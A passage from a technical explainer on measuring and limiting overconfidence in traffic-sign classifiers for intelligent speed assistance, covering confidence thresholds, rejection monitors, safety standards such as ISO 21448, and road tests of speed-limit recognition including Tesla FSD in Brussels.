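2. Run the complete system, including the car's own tracker, on the calibration tracks. For each track, record the combined class probabilities at that moment and whether the answer was right.
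3. Fit the temperature, or an error rate for each group of tracks, to these combined results.
4. Run the test tracks, which must show other physical signs, and calculate the signed gap, the ECE and the number of confident errors with one result per track. Repeat the calculation after, say, two, five and ten frames.
5. Run tracks of unknown signs with the same settings and record how many the car accepts.

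Counting one result per track leaves much less data than counting every image. At the Fraunhofer vote's error rate of 3.69% after ten frames, 392 tracks would contain only about 14 errors. Fourteen errors are enough to detect a large signed gap but too few to show how errors are distributed across confidence levels. A more accurate combining rule makes fewer errors, so the evaluator needs more physical signs to measure its overconfidence.

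## Setting a confidence threshold and counting the errors that pass it

The software in a car acts on an answer only if the classifier's confidence in it reaches a threshold, so wrong answers below the threshold never reach the driver. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many wrong answers pass the threshold and how many right ones fall below it.

### Coverage and remaining error

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the software accepts the answer. Two error rates go with it, and they differ in what they divide by:

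error among accepted answers = accepted wrong answers / accepted answers

remaining error rate = accepted wrong answers / all inputs

The remaining error rate is the coverage multiplied by the error rate among accepted answers. The remaining accuracy rate is the number of correct accepted answers divided by the total number of inputs, so the two rates add up to the coverage.

The hypothetical test of 1,000 crops shows how these rates change with the threshold. The table uses the finer division of the test's most confident group, with 600 crops at 0.999 (15 errors) and 300 at 0.972 (3 errors).

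| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Coverage | Error among accepted | Remaining error | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.60 | 980 | 42 | 98% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 93.8% |
| 0.90 | 900 | 18 | 90% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 88.2% |
| 0.98 | 600 | 15 | 60% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 58.5% |

Raising the threshold can only remove accepted answers, so coverage and remaining error never rise. The error among accepted answers can rise, as it does between 0.90 and 0.98, where the higher threshold rejects 300 more answers, of which only 3 are wrong. Rejecting every answer would reduce the remaining error to zero, so the remaining error means little unless coverage is reported with it.

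### Remaining error for five confidence measures

The metrics remaining error and remaining accuracy come from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (2020). In it, Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS compared plain softmax confidence, dropout at test time (100 runs per image), a deep ensemble of seven networks, learned confidence and evidential deep learning.

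Learned confidence gives the network a second output, c, between 0 and 1. During training, the program mixes the right answer into the network's prediction, and it mixes in more of it when c is low:

p′(k) = c × p(k) + (1 − c) × y(k)

Here y(k) is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A penalty of −ln(c), multiplied by a weight, stops c from dropping to zero on every image. Suppose the weight is 1 and the network gives the true class a probability of only 0.2. With c = 1, the loss is 1.61. With c = 0.5, the mixed probability is 0.6 and the loss including the penalty is 1.20, so training lowers c. On an easy image with a probability of 0.95, lowering c from 1 to 0.5 would raise the loss from 0.05 to 0.72, so c stays near 1.

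Evidential deep learning replaces softmax with an output layer that estimates the evidence for each class. When the evidence is low for every class, uncertainty is high.

| Images | Reduction in remaining error | Cost in remaining accuracy | Comparison of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | From 0.3% to below 0.1% | Slight | Ensemble best; dropout reached a lower error but lost almost 4 points of accuracy |
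| Ten kinds of animals and vehicles | From almost 12% to 2% | Down to 75% | Ensemble best, learned confidence second, evidential learning close to dropout |
| GTSRB signs | Published only as a curve | Small at lower thresholds | Ensemble best; learned confidence, dropout and softmax close together |

Henne and colleagues warn that the results for digits depend on a few errors. On GTSRB they left out evidential learning because it did not work reasonably well with either network they tried.

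Softmax did better on traffic signs than the researchers had expected, which they attribute to their small, six-layer network. With VGG16, a larger network, softmax confidence was much less useful for removing errors on images of animals and vehicles. Learned confidence worked better with VGG16, so they tested it on VGG16 and the other methods on the small network. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the network.

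The methods also need different thresholds, so a developer who changes the confidence measure has to choose the threshold again. Softmax, dropout and the ensemble rarely gave low confidences, and thresholds around 0.8 best separated their right answers from their wrong ones. Learned confidence and evidential learning gave low values to most wrong answers and some right ones, which left a wide range of usable thresholds.

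### Choosing the threshold

The procedure has four steps:

1. State the tolerable error rate and what it is a share of, for example "at most 1% of displayed speed limits are wrong".
2. Run the complete system on held-out tracks. For each candidate threshold, count the accepted tracks and the wrong ones among them, and choose the lowest threshold that meets the target with some margin for chance.
3. Fix the threshold and run the system once on fresh tracks that show other physical signs.
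4. Run it on OOD images and in worse conditions with the same threshold.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 held-out tracks. At a threshold of 0.90, the system accepts 920 and gets 12 wrong, or 1.3%. At 0.95, it accepts 880 and gets 3 wrong, or 0.34%, and with 95% confidence the true error rate is below about 0.9%. The developer chooses 0.95. On 1,000 fresh tracks, the system accepts 875 and gets 5 wrong, or 0.57%. The upper limit is now 1.2%, so the developer cannot yet confirm that the system meets the target. The developer needs either more fresh tracks at this threshold or a higher threshold tested on another fresh set.

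The fresh tracks are necessary because the developer picked 0.95 for its good result, which may have been partly luck. Counting one result per track also matters because, if the software displays the limit from the first frame that passes the threshold, every frame is another chance to display a wrong one. If each frame had a 1% chance of an accepted error, independent of the other frames, 9.6% of ten-frame tracks would contain at least one.

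Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, set the threshold differently. They argue that the errors a developer can collect in advance may not represent those that occur in use, so they fix the share of right answers that the system may reject. They tested this on European traffic signs with a fairly weak network:

| Method | Error without a threshold | 1% of right answers rejected | 10% of right answers rejected |
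|---|---|---|---|
| One network, softmax confidence | 21% | Coverage 89%, error among accepted 12% | Coverage 74%, error among accepted 4% |
| 50 networks, averaged | 19% | Coverage 84%, error among accepted 6% | Coverage 68%, error among accepted 1% |

This rule limits how many correct answers are rejected but does not guarantee any particular error rate, so the developer still has to count the errors that pass the threshold.

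Their results also show why the threshold needs testing in other conditions. For handwritten digits, a threshold that rejected 10% of right answers left an error rate of at most 0.5% among accepted answers. On corrupted digits, the same threshold left an error rate of 4%, even though it accepted only 49% of the images, down from 88%. The corruptions hardly affected accuracy on traffic signs, so the sign results don't show how well the threshold would work in severe conditions.

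Unknown signs add errors that a test on known signs cannot measure. In the earlier example, 40% of unknown signs passed a threshold of 0.90. On a drive with 1,000 known and 50 unknown signs, the car would accept 900 answers for known signs, 18 of them wrong, and 20 answers for unknown signs, all wrong. The error rate among accepted answers would be 4.1%, about double the 2.0% measured on known signs.

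### How many signs a low error rate requires

If the true error rate is p, the probability that n independent signs produce no errors is (1 − p) to the power of n. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A single error raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and three errors raise it to about 7.8.

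| Error rate to support | Signs needed with no errors | With one error | With three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 780 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 7,800 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 78,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 470,000 | 780,000 |

Only accepted signs count toward a claim about accepted answers. At 90% coverage, the developer has to test about 3,300 signs to get 3,000 accepted ones.

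Even if a developer tested a system on all 1,307 physical signs in GTSRB's training part and found no errors, the result could not support a claim that the error rate is below 0.23%. The test by Meding and colleagues used about 30,000 tracks, enough to support a claim of 0.01%, but only if the system made no errors on the signs it accepted.

Even a very low error rate can matter in a large fleet. If a million cars each read 100 speed limit signs a day, an error rate of 0.001% produces 1,000 wrong readings every day. The formula also assumes that the test signs are a random sample of those the cars will encounter, so a bound calculated from 3,000 signs in one city in dry weather does not apply to snow.

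### Errors that no threshold catches

An answer with a confidence of 0.999 passes every threshold up to 0.999, whether it is right or wrong. In the table of 1,000 crops, 15 errors and 585 right answers have that confidence, so a threshold high enough to reject the errors would also reject the right answers. In the GTSRB test by Henne and colleagues, the softmax curve ended at a higher remaining error than the others. They tried thresholds up to 0.995, so softmax must have given some wrong answers at least that much confidence.

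To catch such errors, the system needs information besides the confidence. Scholz, Hauer and colleagues, in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring* (2022), trained a second network, the monitor, to recognise images that the classifier finds difficult:

1. Train the classifier on part of the training images.
2. Run it on the rest and compute the loss (the negative log-likelihood) for each image.
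3. Label each image "reject" if its loss is above a limit and "keep" if it is not.
4. Train the monitor to predict these labels from the images alone.

The classifier is wrong only if the true class gets a probability below 0.5, or a loss above −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.693. A limit just below that value should therefore separate the errors from nearly all correct answers. But the monitor did not learn the distinction properly with a limit of 0.6, and Scholz and colleagues conclude that it needs enough "reject" examples. For GTSRB, they lowered the limit to 0.005. The monitor then learned to reject any image whose true class had a probability below 0.995, including many that the classifier got right.

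| GTSRB | Rejected | Remaining error | Remaining accuracy | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 0% | 9.52% | 90.48% | 9.5% |
| Monitor | 44.69% | 2.11% | 53.21% | 3.8% |
| Softmax threshold of 0.80 | 14.81% | 2.29% | 82.87% | 2.7% |

Scholz and colleagues report that rejection reduced the error rate by up to an order of magnitude. At the settings they tabulate, the remaining error fell by a factor of 4.5 on GTSRB and almost 6 on a set of clothing images. The monitor did better than random rejection, which would have left an error of 5.3% at the same rejection rate of 44.69%. But the softmax threshold left nearly the same error while rejecting a third as many images, and the answers it accepted were more often right.

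The monitor's advantage is that it caught some errors at every level of confidence, while the softmax threshold let through every error at 0.80 or above. But the monitor did little to catch confusion between speed limits, which matters most for ISA. The classifier in this experiment was also weak. A classifier with 99% accuracy would make only about 78 errors on the 7,840 images that Scholz and colleagues used to train the monitor, leaving few confident errors to train it on.

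*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) presents SPROUT, a program that computes nine uncertainty measures for each answer a classifier gives. These include the highest class probability, the entropy, agreement with other classifiers and how well a separate network can reconstruct the input. A random forest then uses these values to either pass the answer on or withhold it. SPROUT returns a yes-or-no decision, whereas the uncertainty wrappers described earlier return an error probability.

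In the best case, on network traffic data, SPROUT withheld all the errors of a simple classifier that was wrong 22.63% of the time, and almost none of its correct answers. In a less favourable case, it halved the errors of a decision tree, but 40% of the answers it withheld were correct, which lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 80.2%. The most influential measures were disagreement between classifiers trained on different parts of the data and agreement with a second classifier. The highest class probability contributed little. Zoppi and colleagues did not test SPROUT on traffic signs or on deep networks designed for images, and some of its measures are slow to compute.

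Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg, in *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving* (2021), applied the idea of disagreement to traffic signs. Their main network chooses one of the 43 GTSRB classes. Two other networks identify only the sign's shape and colours, and a specialised network then classifies the sign within the matching group, such as danger signs. The system answers only if all the networks agree.

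The main network alone got 388 of 10,000 test images wrong. With the check, the system gave no answer for 561 images, of which the main network had got 323 wrong and 238 right. The remaining 65 errors were 0.69% of the answers given. The check removed 83% of the errors and 2.5% of the right answers, which looks like a good trade-off, but Agarwal and colleagues did not compare the check with a simple threshold on the main network's confidence.

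N-version systems also use several separately built classifiers, but let them vote. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) combined three networks and gave more weight to those that made fewer dangerous errors. They scored every possible confusion of two GTSRB classes as 0 (harmless), 1 (minor) or 10 (severe). A network's risk score is the total score of its errors divided by the number of images, and its weight in the vote is inversely proportional to that risk score.

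On half of the official test set, about 6,315 images, the best single network made 17 severe and 27 minor errors, which gives a risk score of (170 + 27)/6,315 = 0.031. The weighted vote made 11 severe and 24 minor errors, for a score of 0.021. An unweighted average of the probabilities made 14 severe errors. On a second random split, the best network made 16 severe errors and the weighted vote 14, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

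This vote cannot reject an image. A strong attack reduced its accuracy to 62%, so the system would have given a wrong answer for the other 38% of images. A developer could add a threshold, but Gao and colleagues did not test one.

### Weighing errors by their consequences

A single threshold treats a confidence of 0.90, which implies a 10% chance of error, the same way for every sign, although the consequences of an error differ. If the car displays "80" where the limit is 30, the driver may speed past a school. If it displays "30" where the limit is 80, the driver will probably notice, although a car that controls its own speed might brake suddenly.

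A cost table makes the difference explicit. The costs here are invented, in arbitrary units:

| True limit | Display "30" | Display "80" | Display nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 100 | 2 |
| 80 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose these are the only two classes. If the classifier gives "80" a probability of 0.90, displaying "80" has an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 = 10. Displaying nothing has a loss of only 2, so the software should display nothing. If the classifier gives "30" a probability of 0.90, displaying "30" has an expected loss of 0.10 × 10 = 1, so the software should display it. The threshold at which displaying a sign becomes worthwhile is therefore 0.98 for "80" and 0.80 for "30".

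The calculation works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If the classifier assigns "80" a probability of 0.99 but is right only 95% of the time, the expected cost appears to be 1 but is really 5. The software would then display the limit when it should display nothing.

Gao and colleagues rate misreading a speed limit of 30 as 80 and misreading 80 as 30 as equally severe, although they rate some other pairs of signs in their matrix differently in the two directions. A developer who uses such a matrix for ISA should first check the ratings for speed limits.

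Risk also depends on how likely each confusion is. This is hard to measure because 43 classes allow 43 × 42 = 1,806 confusions, and the main network of Agarwal and colleagues made only 388 errors. They therefore used the training images to estimate which confusions the network was prone to. For each class, they modelled the distribution of the logits and measured how much it overlapped with that of every other class. They rated the likelihood of confusion as high for the quarter of confusions with the most overlap, moderate for the middle half and low for the quarter with the least.

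| Rank | Errors by the main network | Errors stopped by the agreement check |
|---|---|---|
| High | 284 | 79% |
| Moderate | 103 | 94% |
| Low | 1 | 100% |

The ranking predicted fairly well where errors would occur. The network's most likely confusions were also the hardest to catch, probably because the additional networks tend to confuse the same signs. With random noise added to the images, the check stopped only 69% of the high-ranked errors.

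The ranking does not account for harm, and it always ranks mistaking sign A for sign B the same as mistaking B for A. A developer could combine it with a table of how harmful each error is, and set the strictest thresholds for answers that are easy to confuse and dangerous when wrong.

### The cost of rejecting too much

Rejecting an answer doesn't make the situation safe, because the car then has to rely on something else. Suppose it falls back on a map that is wrong for 3% of signs, and that the map is equally reliable for signs the classifier finds easy or difficult. For the 1,000 crops, treated as separate signs, the errors are:

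| Threshold | Errors in accepted answers | Map errors on rejected signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.60 | 42 | 0.6 | 42.6 |
| 0.90 | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| 0.98 | 15 | 12 | 27 |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.98 removes three errors by the classifier but adds nine by the map. The classifier was wrong on only 1% of the additional crops rejected, so the car replaced its answers with less accurate ones from the map. If the map were wrong for only 0.5% of signs, raising the threshold would reduce total errors from 18.5 to 17, making the higher threshold slightly better. The right threshold therefore depends on the fallback as well as the classifier.

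If there is no map, the car may fall back on the driver. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a partially automated car could switch the function off when the system reaches no decision, and that a more automated one could hand control to the driver. Neither is practical if it happens too often. At the GTSRB monitor's 44.69% rejection rate, the function would be unavailable for almost half of the images.

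Rejections can also fall mainly on a few classes. The monitor rejected every image of three rare GTSRB classes, so a car using it would never report those signs. These classes would show no errors among accepted answers, because none of their images were accepted. An evaluator should therefore report coverage for each class alongside the errors.

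## What safety standards and road tests show about overconfidence

To show that a car is safe, its maker writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Counting the wrong answers that pass a threshold doesn't show whether the car is safe. Safety standards set out what the argument must cover, and road tests show how often finished cars display a wrong speed limit.

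### What a safety case has to argue

Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, point out that only a whole system can be safe or unsafe, not a neural network on its own. Safety engineers start with the hazards a vehicle can cause, derive safety goals from them, and work down to requirements for individual components.

Suppose the limit is 30 and the classifier reads "80" with a confidence of 0.97. The hazard is that the car will travel at 80. A confidence threshold of 0.90 would not reject this reading, so the safety case must specify another safeguard, such as a comparison with the map, a vote over later frames or the driver. It must also include measurements of how often each safeguard, including the driver, catches such errors.

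The threshold and the map check may also fail together. If the threshold lets through one misreading in five and the map check one in ten, the car displays one misreading in 50, provided the two fail independently. At roadworks, their failures may be linked. If the classifier misreads a temporary "30" as "80" and the map still has the old limit of 80, the misreading matches the map and the map check lets it through every time.

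### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A classifier that misreads a "40" sign because it has no class for it is not faulty in this sense. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) explain in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that such errors fall under ISO 21448, which covers hazards from a function that works as designed but does not perform well enough. Engineers call this field safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF.

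ISO 21448 describes how a weakness turns into a hazard. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, who like Willers and colleagues work at the car parts supplier Bosch, illustrate this with an unfamiliar sign that requires the car to stop. The same steps apply to an unknown speed limit:

| Step in ISO 21448 | Unfamiliar stop sign | "40" sign, classifier without that class |
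|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The network generalises poorly to signs unlike its training data | The classifier cannot answer "40" |
| Triggering condition | Such a sign appears | The car passes a "40" |
| Output insufficiency | The network does not recognise the sign | The classifier answers "80" with a confidence of 0.97 |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not stop | The car displays 80 and may speed up |

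A wrong output doesn't always lead to a hazard. If the network mistakes an unfamiliar sign for another sign that requires stopping, the car still stops. A confidence threshold can also prevent a hazard by rejecting a wrong output if its confidence is low.

According to Abrecht and colleagues, clause 11 of ISO 21448 requires the maker to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13 requires monitoring on the road to check the risk estimate and find new risks. For a sign classifier, tests with absent classes and advertisements are therefore not enough, because they contain only the unknown images that someone thought to include. Willers and colleagues write that the remaining problems can only be found by chance, in randomly collected road data. If some unforeseen kind of sign appears on average once in 10,000 km, a random sample of 30,000 km has a 95%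 chance of including at least one.

The requirements that the Bosch researchers describe set no limit on the ECE or on the confidence for unknown signs. The maker has to choose the metric and the acceptable value, and justify both. Willers and colleagues call it an open question when a safety concern has been mitigated enough, because in many cases nobody can calculate the metric value at which a network becomes safe. A maker who reports an ECE of 0.02 therefore has to argue that 0.02 is low enough for this function.

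In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, as a publicly available specification, a preliminary kind of standard. It covers an AI component from its requirements and training data to monitoring on the road, but it also leaves the acceptable values to the maker. Abrecht and colleagues, writing shortly before its publication, say that it drew on the idea of "safety concerns", of which they list fourteen. One is that uncertainty estimates are unreliable, especially on data unlike the training data. They suggest monitoring for such data while the car is in use. Their list is for networks that locate objects or label every pixel, not those that give one answer per image, so the maker of a crop classifier has to work out which concerns apply.

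### Why an uncertainty estimate needs a defined reaction

Researchers often justify work on uncertainty by saying that safety-critical systems need it. Aravantinos and Schlicht object that this leaves the connection to safety engineering vague. In their view, an uncertainty estimate helps only as part of a mechanism that detects faults while the car is running. Building such a mechanism takes three steps:

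1. List the faults that could cause the hazard. "Wrong class" is too broad, because mistaking a car for a pedestrian and a pedestrian for a car have different consequences.
2. Design a way to detect each fault, for example a confidence below a threshold.
3. Define what the system does when it detects the fault.

The maker then measures the share of faults that the mechanism detects, which ISO 26262 calls diagnostic coverage. Diagnostic coverage differs from the classifier's coverage.

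In the earlier test of 1,000 crops, a threshold of 0.90 rejected 32 of the 50 errors, so its diagnostic coverage was 64%. That average could hide a serious weakness. Suppose the errors break down as follows:

| Fault | Errors | Rejected at 0.90 | Diagnostic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit read as a higher one | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Limit read as a lower one | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Other signs confused | 30 | 24 | 80% |
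| All | 50 | 32 | 64% |

The threshold catches most of the errors but only 20% of those that would make the car go too fast. A safety case for speed assistance would have to use the 20% figure. It would also have to report the 68 correct answers that the threshold rejected, because diagnostic coverage does not count false alarms.

Aravantinos and Schlicht consider measuring fault detection more promising than checking whether the uncertainty values are realistic. This is a reasonable simplification if the software only compares the confidence with a fixed threshold, because a badly calibrated classifier can still be safe when the threshold catches its dangerous errors.

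Calibration matters when the software uses the confidence as a weight. Willers and colleagues list giving more weight to other sources of information as one possible reaction to low confidence, alongside an emergency manoeuvre or handing control to the driver. Suppose a map is right for 97% of signs, and the classifier gives a different answer with a confidence of 0.99. Software that picks the source with the higher figure will use the classifier's answer. If the classifier's answers at that confidence are right only 90% of the time, the software should have used the map's answer.

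Aravantinos and Schlicht also discuss whether a network's errors are random or systematic. Engineers measure how often hardware fails at random, but they expect software to make the same mistake every time in the same situation, and they fix it once they know about it. A neural network is software, but a slight shift in the image can change its answer unpredictably, so Aravantinos and Schlicht treat its errors much like random ones. This analogy is limited for traffic signs, because an error rate of one in 1,000 could mean either that the classifier misreads each sign occasionally or that it misreads one sign in 1,000 on every pass. In the second case, every car with that classifier misreads the same sign, and a commuter who passes it encounters the error every day.

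### The EU approval test and the Thatcham results

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union must have intelligent speed assistance. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 requires this, and Regulation (EU) 2021/1958 contains the detailed test rules. OKdiario's *Why does the speed limit recognition in your car keep getting it* reports that the car may take the speed limit from road signs, signals from roadside infrastructure, map data or a combination of these.

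Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* describes the approval test as a drive of 250 miles (about 400 km) on different kinds of road. The car has to recognise the correct limit over at least 90% of the distance, and it must display a new limit within two seconds of passing the sign. A car could therefore have the wrong limit for about 40 km and still pass. The pass mark applies to the limit the car reports, however it was obtained, so a car whose map corrects every misread sign scores as well as one whose classifier misreads no signs.

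Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, published its own results for three cars in June 2026. *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* (Hyde, 2026) reports that the cars were driven about 4,500 miles (7,200 km). Thatcham scored the cars by distance, as the EU does, and by the share of speed limit changes they handled correctly. It ignored delays of up to two seconds.

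| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by limit change | Length of a wrong stretch compared with an average stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | About a third |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% | About an eighth |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% | About a sixth |

The last column follows from the two scores if each wrongly handled change led to one stretch with a wrong limit. The MG was wrong over 8.7% of the distance but at 25.7% of the changes, so its wrong stretches were about a third as long as the average stretch between changes. Either the errors fell on short stretches, such as those through villages, or the cars corrected them before the next change. A wrong limit through an entire village is more dangerous than one that disappears after a few seconds.

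Thatcham argues that regulators should score performance at limit changes, because that is when drivers need the information. The percentages also need confidence intervals. If the MG's score came from 500 independent limit changes, its 95% interval would be about 70% to 78%. The interval would be wider if the car passed the same signs repeatedly.

All three cars sometimes displayed limits of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, which do not exist in British law. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, quotes a Thatcham engineer who recommends filtering out such values. This filter needs no confidence score, so it would block a "100" however confident the classifier was. It would not block a 30 mph limit displayed as 50, because both are legal limits.

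Some of the low values may be correct readings. OKdiario describes a Citroën C5 Aircross that continued to display 5 mph for more than three miles after leaving a car park. If a sign in the car park showed "5", the classifier was right, and the error was in applying the sign to the public road.

### Other tests of speed assistance

In November 2026, the British magazine *Auto Express* compared seven newer cars. BMWBlog's *The BMW iX3 Beat Tesla And Volvo* (2026) reports that the BMW iX3 missed no speed limit, while the Tesla Model Y misread limits several times. The test circuit was 60 km long, according to Infostart's *Az egyik autó megnyugtat, a másik felhúz* (2026). If it had 40 limit changes, a car that missed none could still have an error rate of up to 7%. The result suggests that good systems have improved, but it is weak evidence that their error rate is low.

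Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars in Europe, has so far tested each car on a track and over 60 miles of public roads. It rated speed assistance "adequate" in both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, which includes the i5. According to Autocar, it is now extending the road test to around 1,200 miles in at least three countries.

The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to test speed assistance systems on a closed track, according to its draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026). A track is useful for studying the classifier because, if the testers put up signs whose limits are not in any map, a correct display has to come from the camera. But the draft's requirements concern the system's availability, the displayed limit and the warnings, so the test would not show how confident the classifier was.

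### Tesla's supervised driving system in Brussels

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road. The Belgian road safety group Johanna.be published a test of it on 24 September 2026. Its summary, *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse*, reports that FSD exceeded the limit on 55% of the tested 30 km/h stretches in the Brussels region.

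Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* reports that the group drove one new Model 3 for about 400 km over three days in July, in dry weather. The 55% is 16 of 29 stretches, which the car drove 59 times in all. If the stretches were a random sample of such streets, the 95% interval would run from 38% to 72%. The widely quoted average of 44 km/h is the mean of the highest speeds on the stretches where the car exceeded the limit, so it overstates how fast the car typically drove there.

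The car displayed a wrong limit on about 90% of the stretches, more often than it drove at a wrong speed. In many cases, the screen first showed the recognised "30" sign, then gave 50 as the limit in force. Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* adds that the limit changed a few seconds later, without another sign in between, and that a Citroën C3 read every sign correctly on the same stretches.

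Where the screen showed a "30", the classifier was right, and the error came later, when the software decided which limit applied. An outdated map may have overridden the sign, or the software may have ended the 30 zone too early. Underconfidence in the classifier could also have contributed. If the classifier reads "30" with a confidence of 0.80 and the software assigns the map 0.97, the map overrides the correct reading.

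Tesla did not respond to Reuters, whose report appears in Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). Tesla had reported in a study released earlier in September that cars using FSD do not speed excessively and match the speed of surrounding traffic. This does not contradict the Belgian findings, because a car that matches drivers doing 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone also breaks the limit.

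According to Auto.cz, the Czech transport ministry had raised a related concern in June about a function that can adapt the car's maximum speed to the surrounding traffic when confidence in the recognised limit is low. This is the kind of defined reaction to uncertainty that Aravantinos and Schlicht call for, but it is safe only where other drivers keep to the limit. The Belgian testers had turned off a setting called "Contextual Max Speed" and set the permitted excess over the limit to zero, so their results may not cover this function.

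Officials rely on the driver to correct such errors. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that first approved FSD in Europe, stresses that the driver remains responsible and must always stay in control. The Flemish transport ministry told Reuters the same. But the car's error can also mislead the driver. Someone who missed the "30" sign may check the display, which shows 50. A safety case that relies on the driver would need data on how often drivers notice that the displayed limit is wrong.

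### What a wrong limit reveals about the classifier

The Brussels test shows why a count of wrong limits is not a count of misread signs. Several different errors look the same on the display:

| Cause of the wrong limit | Classifier's answer | Possible fault in its confidence |
|---|---|---|
| It misreads the sign | Wrong | Too high |
| The detector misses the sign | None | None |
| It reads a sign for a side road | Right, but irrelevant | None |
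| An outdated map overrides the sign | Right | Possibly too low |
| The software ignores the hours when the limit applies | Right | None |

The last case occurs in practice. In a 100-day trial of FSD described by the University of Queensland (2026), drivers had to intervene more than 90% of the time at time-restricted speed limits, such as those in school zones. Once, the car obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, long after school hours.

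The Thatcham figures do not separate these causes. Thatcham names camera recognition, map data and the combination of sources as areas for improvement. Hyde reports weaknesses in the Tesla's map data for rural roads and in how the car handled LED signs. Euro NCAP notes that the hybrid version of the MG ZS combines map data with camera input. The MG's error rate of 25.7% therefore does not show whether its classifier misreads a quarter of the signs or hardly any.

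A good road result also does not show that the classifier's confidence is reliable. A car whose accurate map always overrides its camera would score almost 100% even if its classifier gave every wrong answer a confidence of 0.99. The overconfidence would appear only when the map was missing or out of date and the car had to rely on the classifier.

### What a maker would have to log and disclose

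To find out how much the classifier contributes, the maker has to record what happened inside the car at each change of limit:

- the class probabilities for each frame, and the combined answer with its confidence
- the limit stored in the map, and the date of the map data
- the confidence threshold, and the rule that selected the displayed limit
- the displayed limit, with the time, place and software version
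- the true limit, which a person establishes afterwards from the images or a survey of the road

Suppose the maker logs 1,000 limit changes in this way and finds the following:

| Result | Limit changes |
|---|---|
| Sign misread, answer rejected by the threshold | 20 |
| Sign misread with high confidence, error stopped by the map check | 45 |
| Sign misread with high confidence, wrong limit displayed | 15 |
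| Wrong limit displayed for another reason | 85 |

An outside tester would see 100 wrong limits and report 90% accuracy, close to the BMW i5's result. Only 15 of the 100 came from misread signs, but the classifier had misread 80. The threshold caught 20 of these, a diagnostic coverage of 25%, which left 60 confident errors. The map check caught 45 of those, or 75%. A safety case for roads without reliable map data would have to assume that all 60 confident errors reach the driver.

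The public evidence on FSD mostly concerns the behaviour of the whole car. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* mentions more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and a comparison with data from Teslas without the system. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of safety studies, acknowledges that drivers choose where to use FSD, which can bias comparisons with manual driving, and describes tests on fixed routes in six European cities as a partial remedy. Neither kind of evidence distinguishes errors caused by a misread sign from those caused by an outdated map.

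A manufacturer could close most of the gap without publishing any images by disclosing, for each software version, the number of physical signs tested, the share of answers accepted, the error rate among those answers, the share of unknown signs accepted, and the diagnostic coverage for each dangerous confusion. The road monitoring that ISO 21448 requires could supply much of this data.

A maker that saves storage by logging only the places where the classifier and the map disagree would miss the roadworks where an old map gives 80 and the classifier misreads the sign as 80. The maker therefore also needs a random sample of places where the two agree, with a person checking the true limit at each one.
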